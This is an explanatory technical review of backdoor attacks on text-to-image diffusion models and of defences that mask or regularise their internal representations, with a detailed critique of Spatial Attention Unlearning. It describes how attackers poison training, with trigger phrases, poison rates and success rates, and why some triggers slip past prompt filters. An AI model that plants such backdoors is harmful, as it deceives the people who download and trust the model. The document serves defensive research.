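# Defences that act on the internal representations of diffusion models to remove backdoors

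## How backdoors enter diffusion models and where a defence can act

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in small steps. The best-known example is Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image system used in much of the research on backdoors in diffusion models. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has planted in a model to appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or a pattern in the starting noise. The trigger makes the model produce the backdoor target, such as a fixed picture, a logo in one corner, or a cat where the prompt asked for a dog. Otherwise, the model works as its users expect.

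Backdoors can enter diffusion models through published weights, which most users download because training a model from scratch is so expensive. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2022) describes the typical victim as a user who downloads such a model, measures its image quality, and accepts it if the results match the publisher's claims. A well-made backdoor passes this check, so one group of defences acts on the values that the network computes between the prompt and the image.

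### From noise to image

Training starts by spoiling images. The forward process adds Gaussian noise to a clean image $x_0$ over $T$ timesteps, often 1,000, on a fixed schedule. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, a single formula gives the spoiled image at any timestep $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

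Here $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the per-step factors $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_t$, each between 0 and 1, so it shrinks as $t$ grows. As a result, $x_t$ goes from nearly the original image at low timesteps to nearly pure noise at high timesteps. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ by minimising the squared error between its estimate and $\epsilon$.

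Generation runs the other way. It begins with pure noise $x_T$ and applies the reverse step once per timestep. In the version that Truong, Dang and Le (2024) derive in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, the step amounts to

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - w_t\,\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z, \qquad w_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\hat\epsilon_t$ is the network's noise prediction for $x_t$, the schedule fixes its weight $w_t$, $z$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ sets the strength of that fresh noise. In words: subtract a scaled share of the predicted noise, rescale, and add a little new noise. The noise prediction is the only term in this formula that comes from the network. So a backdoor that changes the course of denoising has to pass through that prediction at one timestep or another, wherever in the model its author put it.

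A text-to-image model needs a few more parts. Zhai, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, divide Stable Diffusion into three modules. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or piece of a word). An autoencoder compresses images into a smaller representation, the latent, and its decoder turns a finished latent back into pixels. The denoiser takes the noisy latent, the timestep and the encoded prompt, and predicts the noise in the latent. In earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a series of layers and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Newer systems often use a transformer instead, which cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence (Xu, Huang and colleagues,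 2026, *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*).

The prompt reaches the picture through cross-attention layers in the denoiser. The formula, in the form that Wei, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give in *Responsible Diffusion*, is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries $Q$ come from positions in the image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the prompt's tokens, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. For each image position, the softmax gives every token a weight, and these weights add up to 1. One token's weights, laid out over the image, form that token's cross-attention map. Xu and colleagues report that these maps link words to pixels quite well, so the map for "dog" tends to cover the dog.

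At generation time, the denoiser usually runs twice per step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one. The sampler multiplies the difference between the two predictions by a guidance scale, which makes images follow the prompt more closely. If the prompt contains a trigger phrase, the scale multiplies the trigger's contribution too.

### The two-part loss

An ordinary model trains on one kind of data. A backdoored model trains on two, and a general form of its loss is

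$$L(\theta) = (1-p)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{clean}}\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\big\|^2 \;+\; p\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{poisoned}}\big\|\epsilon' - \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t,c')\big\|^2$$

Here $p$ is the poison rate, the share of training examples that carry the trigger, and $c$ is the encoded prompt. Primes mark the poisoned versions, so $\epsilon'$ is the noise prediction that leads towards the backdoor target. The clean part serves the attacker's first aim, utility, which means that the model should perform like an untampered one when the trigger is absent. The poisoned part serves specificity, which means that the trigger should reliably produce the target. Both names come from Chou and colleagues, who found that a poison rate of 5% was enough for their attack. In later work the weights of the two parts are often set separately and need not equal the share of poisoned images.

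Backdoored models can preserve image quality on clean prompts so well that the victim's quality check is nearly useless for detecting them. Zhai and colleagues planted eight backdoors in Stable Diffusion and computed each model's Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on clean prompts. FID measures the distance between sets of images, and lower is better. The clean model scored 12.97, while the backdoored models scored between 12.75 and 13.44, two of them slightly better than the clean model.

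### Six attacks that defenders test against

Backdoors in image generators existed before diffusion models became popular. In 2021, Rawat and others proposed several ways to plant them in generative adversarial networks (an earlier kind of generator, which learns by competing against a second network), along with some defences.

The first backdoor attacks on diffusion models put the trigger in the starting noise. BadDiffusion (Chou et al., 2022) trains the model to produce a fixed target image when the noise contains a faint pattern. In one demonstration, adding a pair of glasses to the noise made a celebrity-face generator produce a single cat picture. TrojDiff (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) either blends an image into the noise or adds a small patch to it. Its target can be a class of images the model already knows, a class absent from its training data, or a single picture. For the absent class,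 the attack success rate stayed above 98%, with almost no loss of performance on clean noise. Such triggers all shift the mean of the starting noise away from zero and towards the pattern.

*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) extends BadDiffusion to more kinds of diffusion model and to the faster samplers that people use in practice. Another version of the attack puts the trigger in the caption of a text-to-image model and leaves the text encoder untouched, so VillanDiffusion belongs to both the noise-trigger and text-trigger families.

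Three further attacks use only text triggers, and each alters a different part of the model. BadT2I (Zhai and colleagues) changes the denoiser, and its target can be a patch of pixels, a swapped object or an added style. Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, poisoned only the text encoder. A single odd character in the prompt makes the encoder pass the description of a different picture to the clean denoiser. EvilEdit, which Hao Wang and others published in 2024, edits the weights of the cross-attention layers. In the version that Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used in *Backdoor Sentinel*, the phrase "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. Because EvilEdit uses no training data, it has no poison rate, but its attacker still aims for utility and specificity.

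### One triggered prompt and four places to act

Suppose a user's prompt describes a dog in a field but begins with "I love diffusion", a phrase Zhai and colleagues used as a trigger in one of their models. The image shows the dog in the field, but a small unrelated picture covers the upper left corner. A defender could have intervened at four points.

A defence at the input changes or screens the prompt before the model receives it. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, includes a method that swaps words for synonyms, translates the prompt into Spanish, replaces lookalike characters or scrambles a few letters, aiming to break the trigger while preserving the prompt's meaning. A filter that strips invisible characters would stop the zero-width space that Zhai and colleagues used as their standard trigger. It would not stop "I love diffusion",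 which is made of ordinary words, and attacks with hidden triggers are designed to exploit this kind of weakness.

The next place a defence can act is the internal representation, which consists of the encoded prompt, the attention maps, the latents, the activations of each layer and the noise predictions. Zhai and colleagues found that, in a model with a patch backdoor, the trigger's cross-attention map concentrated on the corner where the patch appeared. A defender can use this kind of signal in two main ways.

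A mask multiplies a representation $h$ by a set of weights $m$, usually between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde h = m \odot h$$

Mask weights near 1 leave a value almost unchanged, and weights near 0 mostly remove it. In the example, a mask over tokens would reduce the attention from image positions to "I love diffusion". A mask over channels would suppress the channels in a layer that respond to the trigger. A mask over positions would suppress the upper left corner of the latent, but something would then have to fill that corner. The token mask may leave some of the trigger's influence in place, because the text encoder in Stable Diffusion lets later tokens use information from earlier ones. The vectors for "dog" and "field" may therefore already carry some of that influence by the time the mask removes the phrase.

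How well a mask can fit also depends on the target. In the same attention maps, the trigger for a dog-to-cat swap concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, while the trigger for a black-and-white style spread over the whole image. A mask over positions therefore suits the patch but not the style backdoor, which has no specific region to mask.

Regularisation changes the model by further training, with an extra term in the loss that penalises unwanted internal behaviour. A typical form is

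$$L = L_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\big\|A_\theta(c') - A_{\text{ref}}(c)\big\|^2$$

where $A$ is an attention map or a noise prediction, $c'$ is the prompt with the trigger, $c$ is the same prompt without it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the extra term counts. In the example, training would continue until the attention and noise predictions for "I love diffusion, a dog in a field" look like those for "a dog in a field". BadT2I's own loss contains a close relative of this term: to keep clean prompts working, the attack ties the model's noise predictions on them to those of a frozen clean copy. The defender applies the same device to the triggered prompts.

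The third place a defence can act is the model's weights. The defender fine-tunes the whole model, prunes suspicious neurons, or edits the layers so that the trigger maps to an empty string. This category overlaps with regularisation, which also changes the weights. The distinction depends on whether an internal signal, such as an attention map, or only the final loss guides the change. Blunt edits can damage the model when the backdoor swaps one object for another. If the trigger phrase contains the word "dog", mapping the phrase to an empty string can erase the model's representation of a dog. Wang and colleagues raise this problem with concept editing in the case of EvilEdit.

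A defender with no access to the model's insides can still check its output by generating several images from slight variations of a prompt and seeing whether they look suspiciously alike. This catches a backdoor that always returns the same picture but does badly on one that adds a patch, because most of each image still varies. Wang and colleagues tested one such detector, UFID, against several attacks and scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered prompt above a random clean one, where 0.5 is guessing. UFID scored 0.98 on VillanDiffusion, but on BadT2I it scored only 0.45 with a single-token trigger and 0.60 with a longer one. Wang and colleagues were comparing UFID with their own method, but the pattern is what one would expect from how UFID works.

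Defences that act inside the model appeared almost as early as the attacks. The BadDiffusion experiments included inference-time clipping, which forces intermediate values into a fixed range at every denoising step. It looked like a promising defence that required little computation, but about six months later Chou and colleagues found it less effective against the wider set of models and samplers in VillanDiffusion.

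### What the measures count and what they miss

Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that yield the backdoor target. It depends heavily on who or what judges whether an image shows the target. For BadT2I's dog-to-cat backdoor, Zhai and colleagues report 65.8%, using a classifier they trained for the purpose. Lin and colleagues reimplemented the attack on a slightly later version of Stable Diffusion and got 40.3% with the multimodal model GPT-4o as judge and 24.8% with a standard image classifier. A drop of twenty points after a defence therefore means little unless the same judge scored the images from before and after it.

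The attack success rate also doesn't measure how well the model otherwise works, so a defence can bring it to zero by ruining the model. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the concept-editing method UCE cut the success rate of EvilEdit from 46.8% to 0.6%, but the FID on clean prompts worsened from 36 to 112.

Removal accuracy instead measures the share of triggered prompts that yield a clean output after the defence. The result depends on what counts as clean. If the target only has to be absent, even a grey smear counts. Removal accuracy also needs to be compared with its value before the defence. EvilEdit's success rate is 46.8% before any defence, so by this loose test the untouched model would already have a removal accuracy of about 53%.

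FID compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of a reference set. It is the usual measure of clean performance, but it doesn't test whether each image matches its prompt. Its values also can't be compared directly between papers. Zhai and colleagues' backdoored models score around 13, while Wang and colleagues' score between 36 and 55 before any repair, because Wang and colleagues measure the distance to images from a clean reference model. They also compute a second FID on triggered prompts, which is useful because it would expose the grey smear.

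The CLIP score measures how well an image fits a text, as the cosine similarity of their embeddings in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. The score depends on the text chosen for comparison. After a defence, an image from a triggered prompt should fit the prompt as the user meant it, whereas attackers measure the fit with the target text. The target score can rank attacks incorrectly. In Lin and colleagues' tests with a dog-to-cat target, the standard classifier detected the target in 95.4% of Rickrolling's images and 37.1% of EvilEdit's, yet EvilEdit had the higher target CLIP score, 26.7 against 23.9. This is probably because Rickrolling discards nearly everything else in the prompt. Only 5.5% of the other content survived, compared with 85% for EvilEdit. The score can also miss small patches, since a change in one corner may barely affect the embedding of the whole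 image.

CLIP-IQA uses the same CLIP model to rate the quality of a single image without a reference image, and higher scores are better. Its score can reflect blur and artefacts that a defence has introduced. A high score does not show that the backdoor has been removed, because a sharp, well-lit image of the backdoor target also scores well.

The false-positive rate, the share of clean inputs that a defence flags or alters, matters for any defence that first decides whether an input is suspicious. Triggered prompts are presumably rare in ordinary use. If one prompt in 10,000 carries a trigger, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about a hundred false alarms for each triggered prompt. Checking many timesteps makes false alarms more common. Wang and colleagues, whose detector looks for jumps in the noise prediction, found that a threshold of three standard deviations gave too many false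 alarms as the number of checked timesteps grew. If the readings were independent and normally distributed, thirty such checks would flag about 4% of clean prompts. The false-positive rate doesn't measure how many triggers a defence misses, so the detection rate is needed as well.

### What the defender knows

Two defences with the same success figures can make very different assumptions, and the biggest difference is whether the defender is assumed to know the trigger. Zhai and colleagues found that a patch backdoor survived 10,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned on captions that contained the trigger. With the trigger at its original position, the backdoor disappeared soon after training began, so a defender who knows both the trigger and its position needs little more than routine retraining. With the trigger at random positions, the backdoor faded more slowly.

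Several defences nevertheless start from a known trigger. Wang and colleagues observe that two attention-based defences, Spatial Attention Unlearning and the self-distillation method SKD-CAG, assume that the trigger words are known. In a real case, the defender would first have to find them. Wei and colleagues divide removal methods into general treatments, such as fine-tuning, and methods that first recover the trigger and then use it to remove the backdoor. Trigger inversion, for instance, reconstructs the trigger by optimisation. Any error in the recovered trigger carries over into the removal.

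What a defender can do depends on their access to the model. A white-box defender has the weights and can mask, retrain or prune. A black-box defender sees only prompts and images. Wang and colleagues consider a grey-box setting between the two, in which an outside auditor receives the noise predictions from each timestep but no weights. The auditor can detect a backdoor and identify the timesteps at which it acts, but only whoever holds the model can repair it.

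Finally, a defender may need clean data. VillanDiffusion assumes that the victim has part of the original clean training set, which is generous for a model downloaded from a public site. Wang and colleagues' auditor needs 500 clean samples to learn what normal noise predictions look like. Their repair method also needs reference images from a second model that behaves normally on the suspicious prompt. Such a model is easy to find for a fine-tuned copy of Stable Diffusion, but the owner of a model trained from scratch on private data may have nothing comparable.

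## Spatial Attention Unlearning: masks over the image latents

A backdoor that always puts the same patch in the same corner is the easiest case for a mask over positions. Zhai and colleagues used BadT2I to plant patches of 128 by 128 pixels in the 512 by 512 images that Stable Diffusion v1.4 produces. Each latent position covers 8 by 8 pixels, so the patch takes up 16 by 16 of the 64 by 64 positions, or a sixteenth of the latent. A defender who could find those 256 positions could replace their contents with something harmless and leave the other 3,840 alone.

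*Backdoor Defense in Diffusion Models via Spatial Attention Unlearning* (Jha, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence based on this idea, called SAU. The defender has the whole model and knows the trigger phrase, but has neither the original training data nor a clean copy of the weights. A backdoored model still generates correct images when the trigger is absent, so the defender can generate images with and without the trigger and compare the model's internal representations in the two cases.

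### From two sets of images to a map of the trigger

The method starts with $N$ clean images and $N$ triggered ones. Write $h_{c,i}$ for the latent of the $i$-th clean image and $h_{p,i}$ for the latent of the $i$-th triggered ("poisoned") image. The defender averages each set and subtracts:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{c,i}, \qquad \mu_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{p,i}, \qquad h_t = \mu_p - \mu_c$$

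The difference $h_t$ serves as the latent of the trigger. Averaging helps because the patch stays the same while the scenes vary from image to image. It works best if each triggered image starts from the same noise as its clean partner, since the two then differ little outside the patch. With unrelated noise, the differences between scenes shrink only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Jha and colleagues do not specify the noise or $N$.

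The paper is also unclear about what $h$ is. It says the latents come from intermediate layers of the U-Net and, more specifically, from its outputs at each timestep. In Stable Diffusion, the U-Net's output is a noise prediction with four channels, whereas its intermediate layers have hundreds of channels and often a coarser grid. The formulas could apply to either, or to the four-channel latent that the U-Net denoises.

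The next step turns $h_t$ into an activation map:

$$A_t = \|h_t\|_2$$

Computed over the channels at each position, this norm gives one number per position, large in the corner with the patch and small elsewhere. To find the trigger's effect in a newly generated image with latent $h_i$, Jha and colleagues then compute a cosine similarity map:

$$S = \cos(h_i, A_t)$$

As printed, this formula does not work. A cosine compares the directions of two vectors of the same length. At each position $h_i$ is a vector with one entry per channel, but $A_t$ is a single number, because the norm has discarded the direction. A programmer could get round the mismatch by copying that number into all $C$ channels, but then it cancels:

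$$\cos(h_i, A_t\mathbf{1}) = \frac{A_t \sum_c h_{i,c}}{\|h_i\|\; A_t\sqrt{C}} = \frac{\sum_c h_{i,c}}{\sqrt{C}\,\|h_i\|}$$

The resulting map would be the same for every trigger. Jha and colleagues probably meant $\cos(h_i, h_t)$, since they describe $S$ as measuring how closely each latent vector matches the trigger's features. That version is well defined and should be high in the corner. It is less reliable elsewhere because a cosine ignores size. Where the trigger has almost no effect, $h_t$ is a tiny vector pointing in a roughly random direction, and two unrelated directions in four dimensions have a cosine above 0.5 about one time in five. Multiplying the cosine by $A_t$ would suppress these false matches, but the method doesn't include that step.

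### Two masks, a blend and a blur

Two masks come out of the similarity map. The primary mask $m_p$ marks positions where the similarity exceeds a threshold $\tau_1$. For the secondary mask $m_s$, the defender first blurs the map with a Gaussian filter $\mathcal{G}$ and then applies a second threshold:

$$m_p = \mathbb{1}(S > \tau_1), \qquad m_s = \mathbb{1}(\mathcal{G}(S,\sigma) > \tau_2)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Blurring spreads high values to neighbouring positions, so with a suitable threshold the secondary mask covers the patch and a rim around it. The rim matters because the patch may affect latent positions just beyond its visible edge.

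Both masks then pass through a sigmoid, which is meant to make the transition between corrected and uncorrected regions gradual:

$$m_{\text{smooth}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(m-0.5)}}$$

The sigmoid can't soften the edge of the mask here, because the masks already contain only zeros and ones, so it can return only two values. With a scale $\beta$ of 10, these are 0.0067 and 0.9933, which leaves the edge almost as abrupt as before. A smaller $\beta$ brings the two values closer together but still leaves a single step at the edge. Applying the sigmoid to $S-\tau_1$, before any thresholding, would have given a gradual edge.

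The smoothed masks control the blend of the poisoned latent $h_p$ with the clean latent $h_c$, in which $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction:

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_p(1-m_p)(1-m_s) + \alpha\,h_c\,m_p + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,h_c\,m_s$$

Finally, the method applies a Gaussian blur to the result to hide any remaining seams. No mask restricts this blur, so it also softens detail far from the patch, although Jha and colleagues describe the unaffected areas as unaltered. They don't specify when the blur happens, but it makes sense only at or near the end of denoising. The denoiser is trained for a particular amount of noise at each timestep, and early on, when the latent is mostly noise, a blur with a standard deviation of one position would remove about 92% of that noise's variance.

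### The blending weights in numbers

Jha and colleagues don't report the values they used for $\beta$, $\alpha$ or the thresholds. A natural choice for a worked example is $\beta = 10$, which makes the masks nearly all-or-nothing, and $\alpha = 1$, which ought to mean full replacement in the worst-affected region. The printed formula then gives these weights:

| Masks on at a position | Weight of poisoned latent | Weight of clean latent | Sum |
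|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.987 | 0.010 | 0.997 |
| Primary only | 0.007 | 0.997 | 1.003 |
| Secondary only | 0.007 | 0.503 | 0.510 |
| Both | 0.00004 | 1.490 | 1.490 |

In an ordinary blend, the weights add up to 1. For example, Blended Latent Diffusion, an established technique for editing one region of an image, gives the new content weight $M$ and the old background weight $1-M$ (*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, 2025). The weights in SAU's formula add up to 1 where neither mask is on and where only the primary mask is on. The second case should be rare, because the secondary mask normally covers the same area as the primary mask.

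In the middle of the patch, both masks are active and the clean latent is added at about one and a half times its proper magnitude. In the rim, only the secondary mask is active. The poisoned latent is almost gone there, but the clean latent replaces it at half magnitude. The decoded image would probably have a corner with exaggerated contrast inside a washed-out frame.

No single value of $\alpha$ makes the weights add up to 1 in both the middle and the rim. When $\alpha$ is about 0.67, the weights add up to 1 in the middle but only 0.34 in the rim. Raising $\alpha$ to about 1.97 brings the rim's total up to 1, but the middle's total is then almost 3.

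The accompanying description is more sensible than the formula. According to Jha and colleagues, less affected regions should keep some of the poisoned latent and receive the clean one at half strength. A formula that does this is

$$w = \alpha\,m_p + \tfrac{\alpha}{2}\,m_s(1-m_p), \qquad h_{\text{final}} = (1-w)\,h_p + w\,h_c$$

With the same settings, $w$ is 0.997 where both masks are on and 0.50 in the rim, and the two weights add up to 1 everywhere. The experiments may well have used something like this, in which case the published equation is just a slip. Jha and colleagues link to no code for SAU, so the formula can't be checked against a released implementation. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same five authors, does link to code, but for a different method that retrains the model's weights.

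### The test on a patch backdoor

Jha and colleagues tested SAU on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with two BadT2I backdoors, one that adds a patch in the top left corner and one that turns the image black and white. They drew their data from 10,000 captioned photographs in MS-COCO, a public image collection. For the patch backdoor, they report results on "more than 100" images, alongside results for two methods that change the model's weights.

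The first, finetune reversal, trains the model for 200 epochs on the original images with the trigger added to their captions. It is a useful reference but an unrealistic defence, because a defender rarely has the unpoisoned originals. The second, Concept Erasure, trains the model to steer away from a named concept, which here is the trigger. Its inventors designed it for concepts such as nudity or an artist's style.

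| Method | Removal accuracy | CLIP-IQA |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model, no defence | not reported | 0.6496 |
| Finetune reversal | 97% | 0.6735 |
| Concept Erasure | 20% | 0.5843 |
| SAU | 100% | 0.7023 |

A defence that succeeds in all 100 trials of a test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a defence fails on a share $f$ of triggered prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in 100 independent trials is $(1-f)^{100}$, which falls to 5% when $f$ is about 0.03. At that rate, a service that received a thousand triggered prompts could still produce about 30 patches.

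The lead over finetune reversal is even smaller. In 100 images per method, finetune reversal failed three times and Spatial Attention Unlearning did not fail. If the two methods were equally good and three failures fell at random among the 200 images, all three would come from finetune reversal about one time in eight.

The gap between Spatial Attention Unlearning and Concept Erasure is far too large to be due to chance, but Concept Erasure was a weak baseline. In the original BadT2I tests, between 1% and 12% of triggered images lacked the patch with no defence, depending on the patch, so Concept Erasure's removal accuracy of 20% is only a modest improvement on doing nothing. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues measured 9% after 200 epochs, 20% after 400 and 13% after 600, so training beyond 400 epochs didn't help.

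That later paper also contains exactly the same patch-backdoor scores for finetune reversal, Concept Erasure and the undefended model. The scores almost certainly come from one set of measurements, so the match isn't a replication. The later paper describes the procedure more clearly, with 100 randomly chosen prompts and people judging whether the patch or style was present. Jha and colleagues don't say who or what did the judging for SAU.

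The CLIP-IQA scores need a cautious reading because they don't measure whether an image matches its prompt. CLIP-IQA compares an image with a pair of opposite descriptions, which are "Good photo." and "Bad photo." in its standard form. In tests reported in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022), the pair "good" and "bad" matched human ratings better than "high quality" and "low quality". However, Jha and colleagues call the 0.7023 a "CLIP score" in their abstract, which is the name of the measure that does compare an image with its prompt, and they mention semantic alignment in the same sentence.

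A single CLIP-IQA score also doesn't show what made the quality high or low, a limitation that *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (2023) set out to address. The rise from 0.6496 to 0.7023 may simply reflect the missing patch. The comparison doesn't include a score for the model before poisoning, which would show how much of the original quality SAU restores. Jha and colleagues also don't report how much the scores vary between images, so it is hard to know whether the 0.03 lead over finetune reversal is meaningful.

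### Why the style backdoor was harder

Jha and colleagues report that SAU only partially mitigated the black-and-white backdoor. They show example images but give no removal accuracy or CLIP-IQA score for it. The 100% figure in their abstract applies only to the patch trigger, although the abstract mentions both pixel-based and style-based triggers before it.

Their explanation, which Zhai and colleagues' attention maps had already suggested, is that a style has no particular region for the similarity map to pick out. But this doesn't fully account for the result. If the map were high everywhere, the primary mask would cover the whole image, the clean latent would replace everything, and the colours would come back. A partial correction suggests that the map was high only in some places, or that the clean latent did not match the scene.

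The averaging step probably adds to the problem. A patch shifts the latent in the same way in every image, but the shift from removing colour depends on the original colour, so a position that is red in one image and blue in another moves in two different directions. These shifts partly cancel when averaged over many images, which leaves only a weak trace of the style in $h_t$ for the similarity map to match.

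"Partial" is hard to interpret without a figure, because even the most successful of the original BadT2I style attacks, the black-and-white one, worked on only 75.7% of triggered prompts. About a quarter of the images would therefore have counted as clean with no defence in place. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report style results for the two older methods, 81% for finetune reversal and 59% for Concept Erasure, but give no comparable figure for SAU.

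### Deleting the trigger instead

The blending formula needs a clean latent $h_c$ for the image being repaired. The average $\mu_c$ can't be used, because the average of a castle, a night sky and a cherry tree is a blur that fits none of them. To fill the corner of a castle picture, the defender needs the latent of the same castle without the patch. The obvious way to get it is to delete the trigger from the prompt and rerun the model from the same starting noise.

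But a defender who has done that already has the clean image. Decoding $h_c$ directly would give a picture without a patch, seam or blur. The masks can only bring back parts of the poisoned run, and the procedure takes about twice the computation of an ordinary generation. Deletion should also work equally well for a style backdoor, which is where SAU struggles. Jha and colleagues did not include deletion among their baselines, but they should have, because it follows from SAU's premise that the backdoored model behaves normally without its trigger.

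Against BadT2I, deleting only part of the trigger can be enough. When Zhai and colleagues trained their model to ignore fragments of "I love diffusion", the patch appeared only if the full phrase began the prompt, so removing one word or moving the phrase prevented it.

Deletion is a poor remedy when the trigger is made of words the user needs. Deleting "beautiful dog" from a prompt attacked with EvilEdit removes the zebra, but it also removes the dog. Deletion is also a poor remedy when the trigger has no fixed words. The attack in *Trigger without Trace* (2025) responds to the structure of a sentence, so there is no phrase to delete.

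SAU still has both difficulties. It needs a clean latent of a beautiful dog, and therefore a prompt that produces one without triggering the backdoor. If "lovely dog" works, the defender can just use the image from that prompt.

Changes to the prompt can work even when the defender doesn't know the trigger. *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested the kind of rewording included in the BackdoorDM benchmark on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with two triggers for each of three attacks. Attack success rates fell from 100% to zero for Rickrolling and for an attack based on Textual Inversion, a technique for teaching a model a new word from a few pictures. For VillanDiffusion's two triggers, they fell from 99% and 100% to 28% and 30%. The paper didn't test BadT2I, so these figures can't be compared directly with SAU's.

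Unlike deleting a known phrase, this approach also alters innocent prompts. Chew and colleagues judged the damage acceptable, partly because FID on ordinary captions improved, but FID doesn't measure whether images match their prompts. In *Trigger without Trace*, a heavy version of the same defence badly lowered the scores for how well ordinary images matched their prompts, and the sentence-structure backdoor still succeeded 35% of the time. Even so, the published tests of SAU don't establish that it beats this defence, as it ought to, since SAU assumes a known trigger and this defence assumes nothing.

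The strongest reason to go beyond filtering prompts is that a filter protects only the service that runs it. Anyone who downloads the model file gets the backdoor without the filter. SAU, as described, has the same weakness, because its formulas edit latents during image generation and leave the model's weights unchanged. The association between trigger and patch therefore remains in the file. Wang and colleagues list SAU among the unlearning methods, but "unlearning" normally means changing a model so that it no longer holds some association. The word "attention" is also loose. Jha and colleagues write in their introduction of adjusting attention weights, but their equations contain none.

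The map of the trigger may be the more useful part of the method. A service might have many images with the same unwanted logo in one corner but not know which words caused it. It could estimate $h_t$ from those images and a set of normal ones, then use the similarity map to flag new images that contain the logo. Blended Latent Diffusion could redraw the flagged corner from a neutral prompt, without needing a clean version of the whole scene. The defender would not have to know the trigger, which otherwise has to be found by a separate search through the model's attention maps or neuron activations. Jha and colleagues did not try this, and it would do little against a backdoor that changes the style or swaps an object.

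## Self-distillation with an attention penalty

A defender can train the model to ignore the trigger instead of deleting it from each prompt, and the repair then stays in the model file. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues do this using Self-Knowledge Distillation with Cross-Attention Guidance (SKD-CAG).

Knowledge distillation usually trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same network is both teacher and student. *SDBC* (2023) had already used this idea to clean backdoored neural networks. In SKD-CAG, the teacher is the backdoored model given a clean prompt, such as "a majestic castle on a hill", and the student is the same model given that prompt with the trigger added. The model still draws a proper castle without the trigger, so it can supply its own training targets.

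The defender needs the weights and the trigger phrase, as with Spatial Attention Unlearning. Training changes only the U-Net, because BadT2I plants its backdoor there.

### Two losses

Each training step runs the U-Net twice at the same timestep, once with the clean prompt and once with the triggered one. The first loss is the mean squared difference between the two noise predictions:

$$L_{\text{pred}} = \frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,k}\big(P^{\text{tea}}_{ijk} - P^{\text{stu}}_{ijk}\big)^2$$

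$W$, $H$ and $C$ are the width, height and number of channels of the prediction. In Stable Diffusion v1.4 they are 64, 64 and 4, so the sum runs over 16,384 values.

The second loss compares cross-attention maps. If $M^n(i,j)$ is the weight that image position $(i,j)$ gives to the $n$-th of $N$ prompt tokens, then

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{NWH}\sum_{n}\sum_{i,j}\big(M^n_{\text{tea}}(i,j) - M^n_{\text{stu}}(i,j)\big)^2$$

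where $W$ and $H$ are now the dimensions of the maps. A weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 combines the two:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{attn}}$$

The first loss would be enough if teacher and student agreed on every latent and timestep, because the triggered prompt would then give exactly the same image as the clean one from the same noise. In practice, training leaves some error, and guidance amplifies it. At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting, an error in the prediction for the prompt is multiplied by 7.5.

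Many settings of the weights would give the same small prediction error. The attention loss favours those in which the word "castle" still influences the same parts of the image as before. It therefore acts as a regularisation term on an internal representation, penalising changes in how the model builds the image even where the noise prediction is already right.

The teacher should be a frozen copy. If its weights changed along with the student's, a model that ignored every prompt would bring $L_{\text{pred}}$ to zero. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues don't mention freezing, though their results would be hard to explain without it. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, use a frozen copy of the compromised text model as the teacher and cut the average attack success rate from 95% to 1%.

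Even with a frozen teacher, neither loss involves the student's behaviour on clean prompts. The student initially matches the teacher on these prompts, but any update made for triggered prompts can change that. A third loss term could preserve this behaviour by comparing the student's and teacher's predictions on the clean prompt. This would require only one more pass through the student, since the teacher's prediction is already computed.

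### The missing attention map

The attention loss has a gap in it. The clean prompt doesn't contain the trigger, so the teacher has no attention map for the trigger's tokens, and the defender has to choose one. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues tried three substitutes:

- **Gaussian noise**, meant to scatter the trigger's attention over the whole image so that it no longer settles on one corner.
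- **A black image**, which is a map of zeros, meant to stop the image from drawing on the trigger at all.
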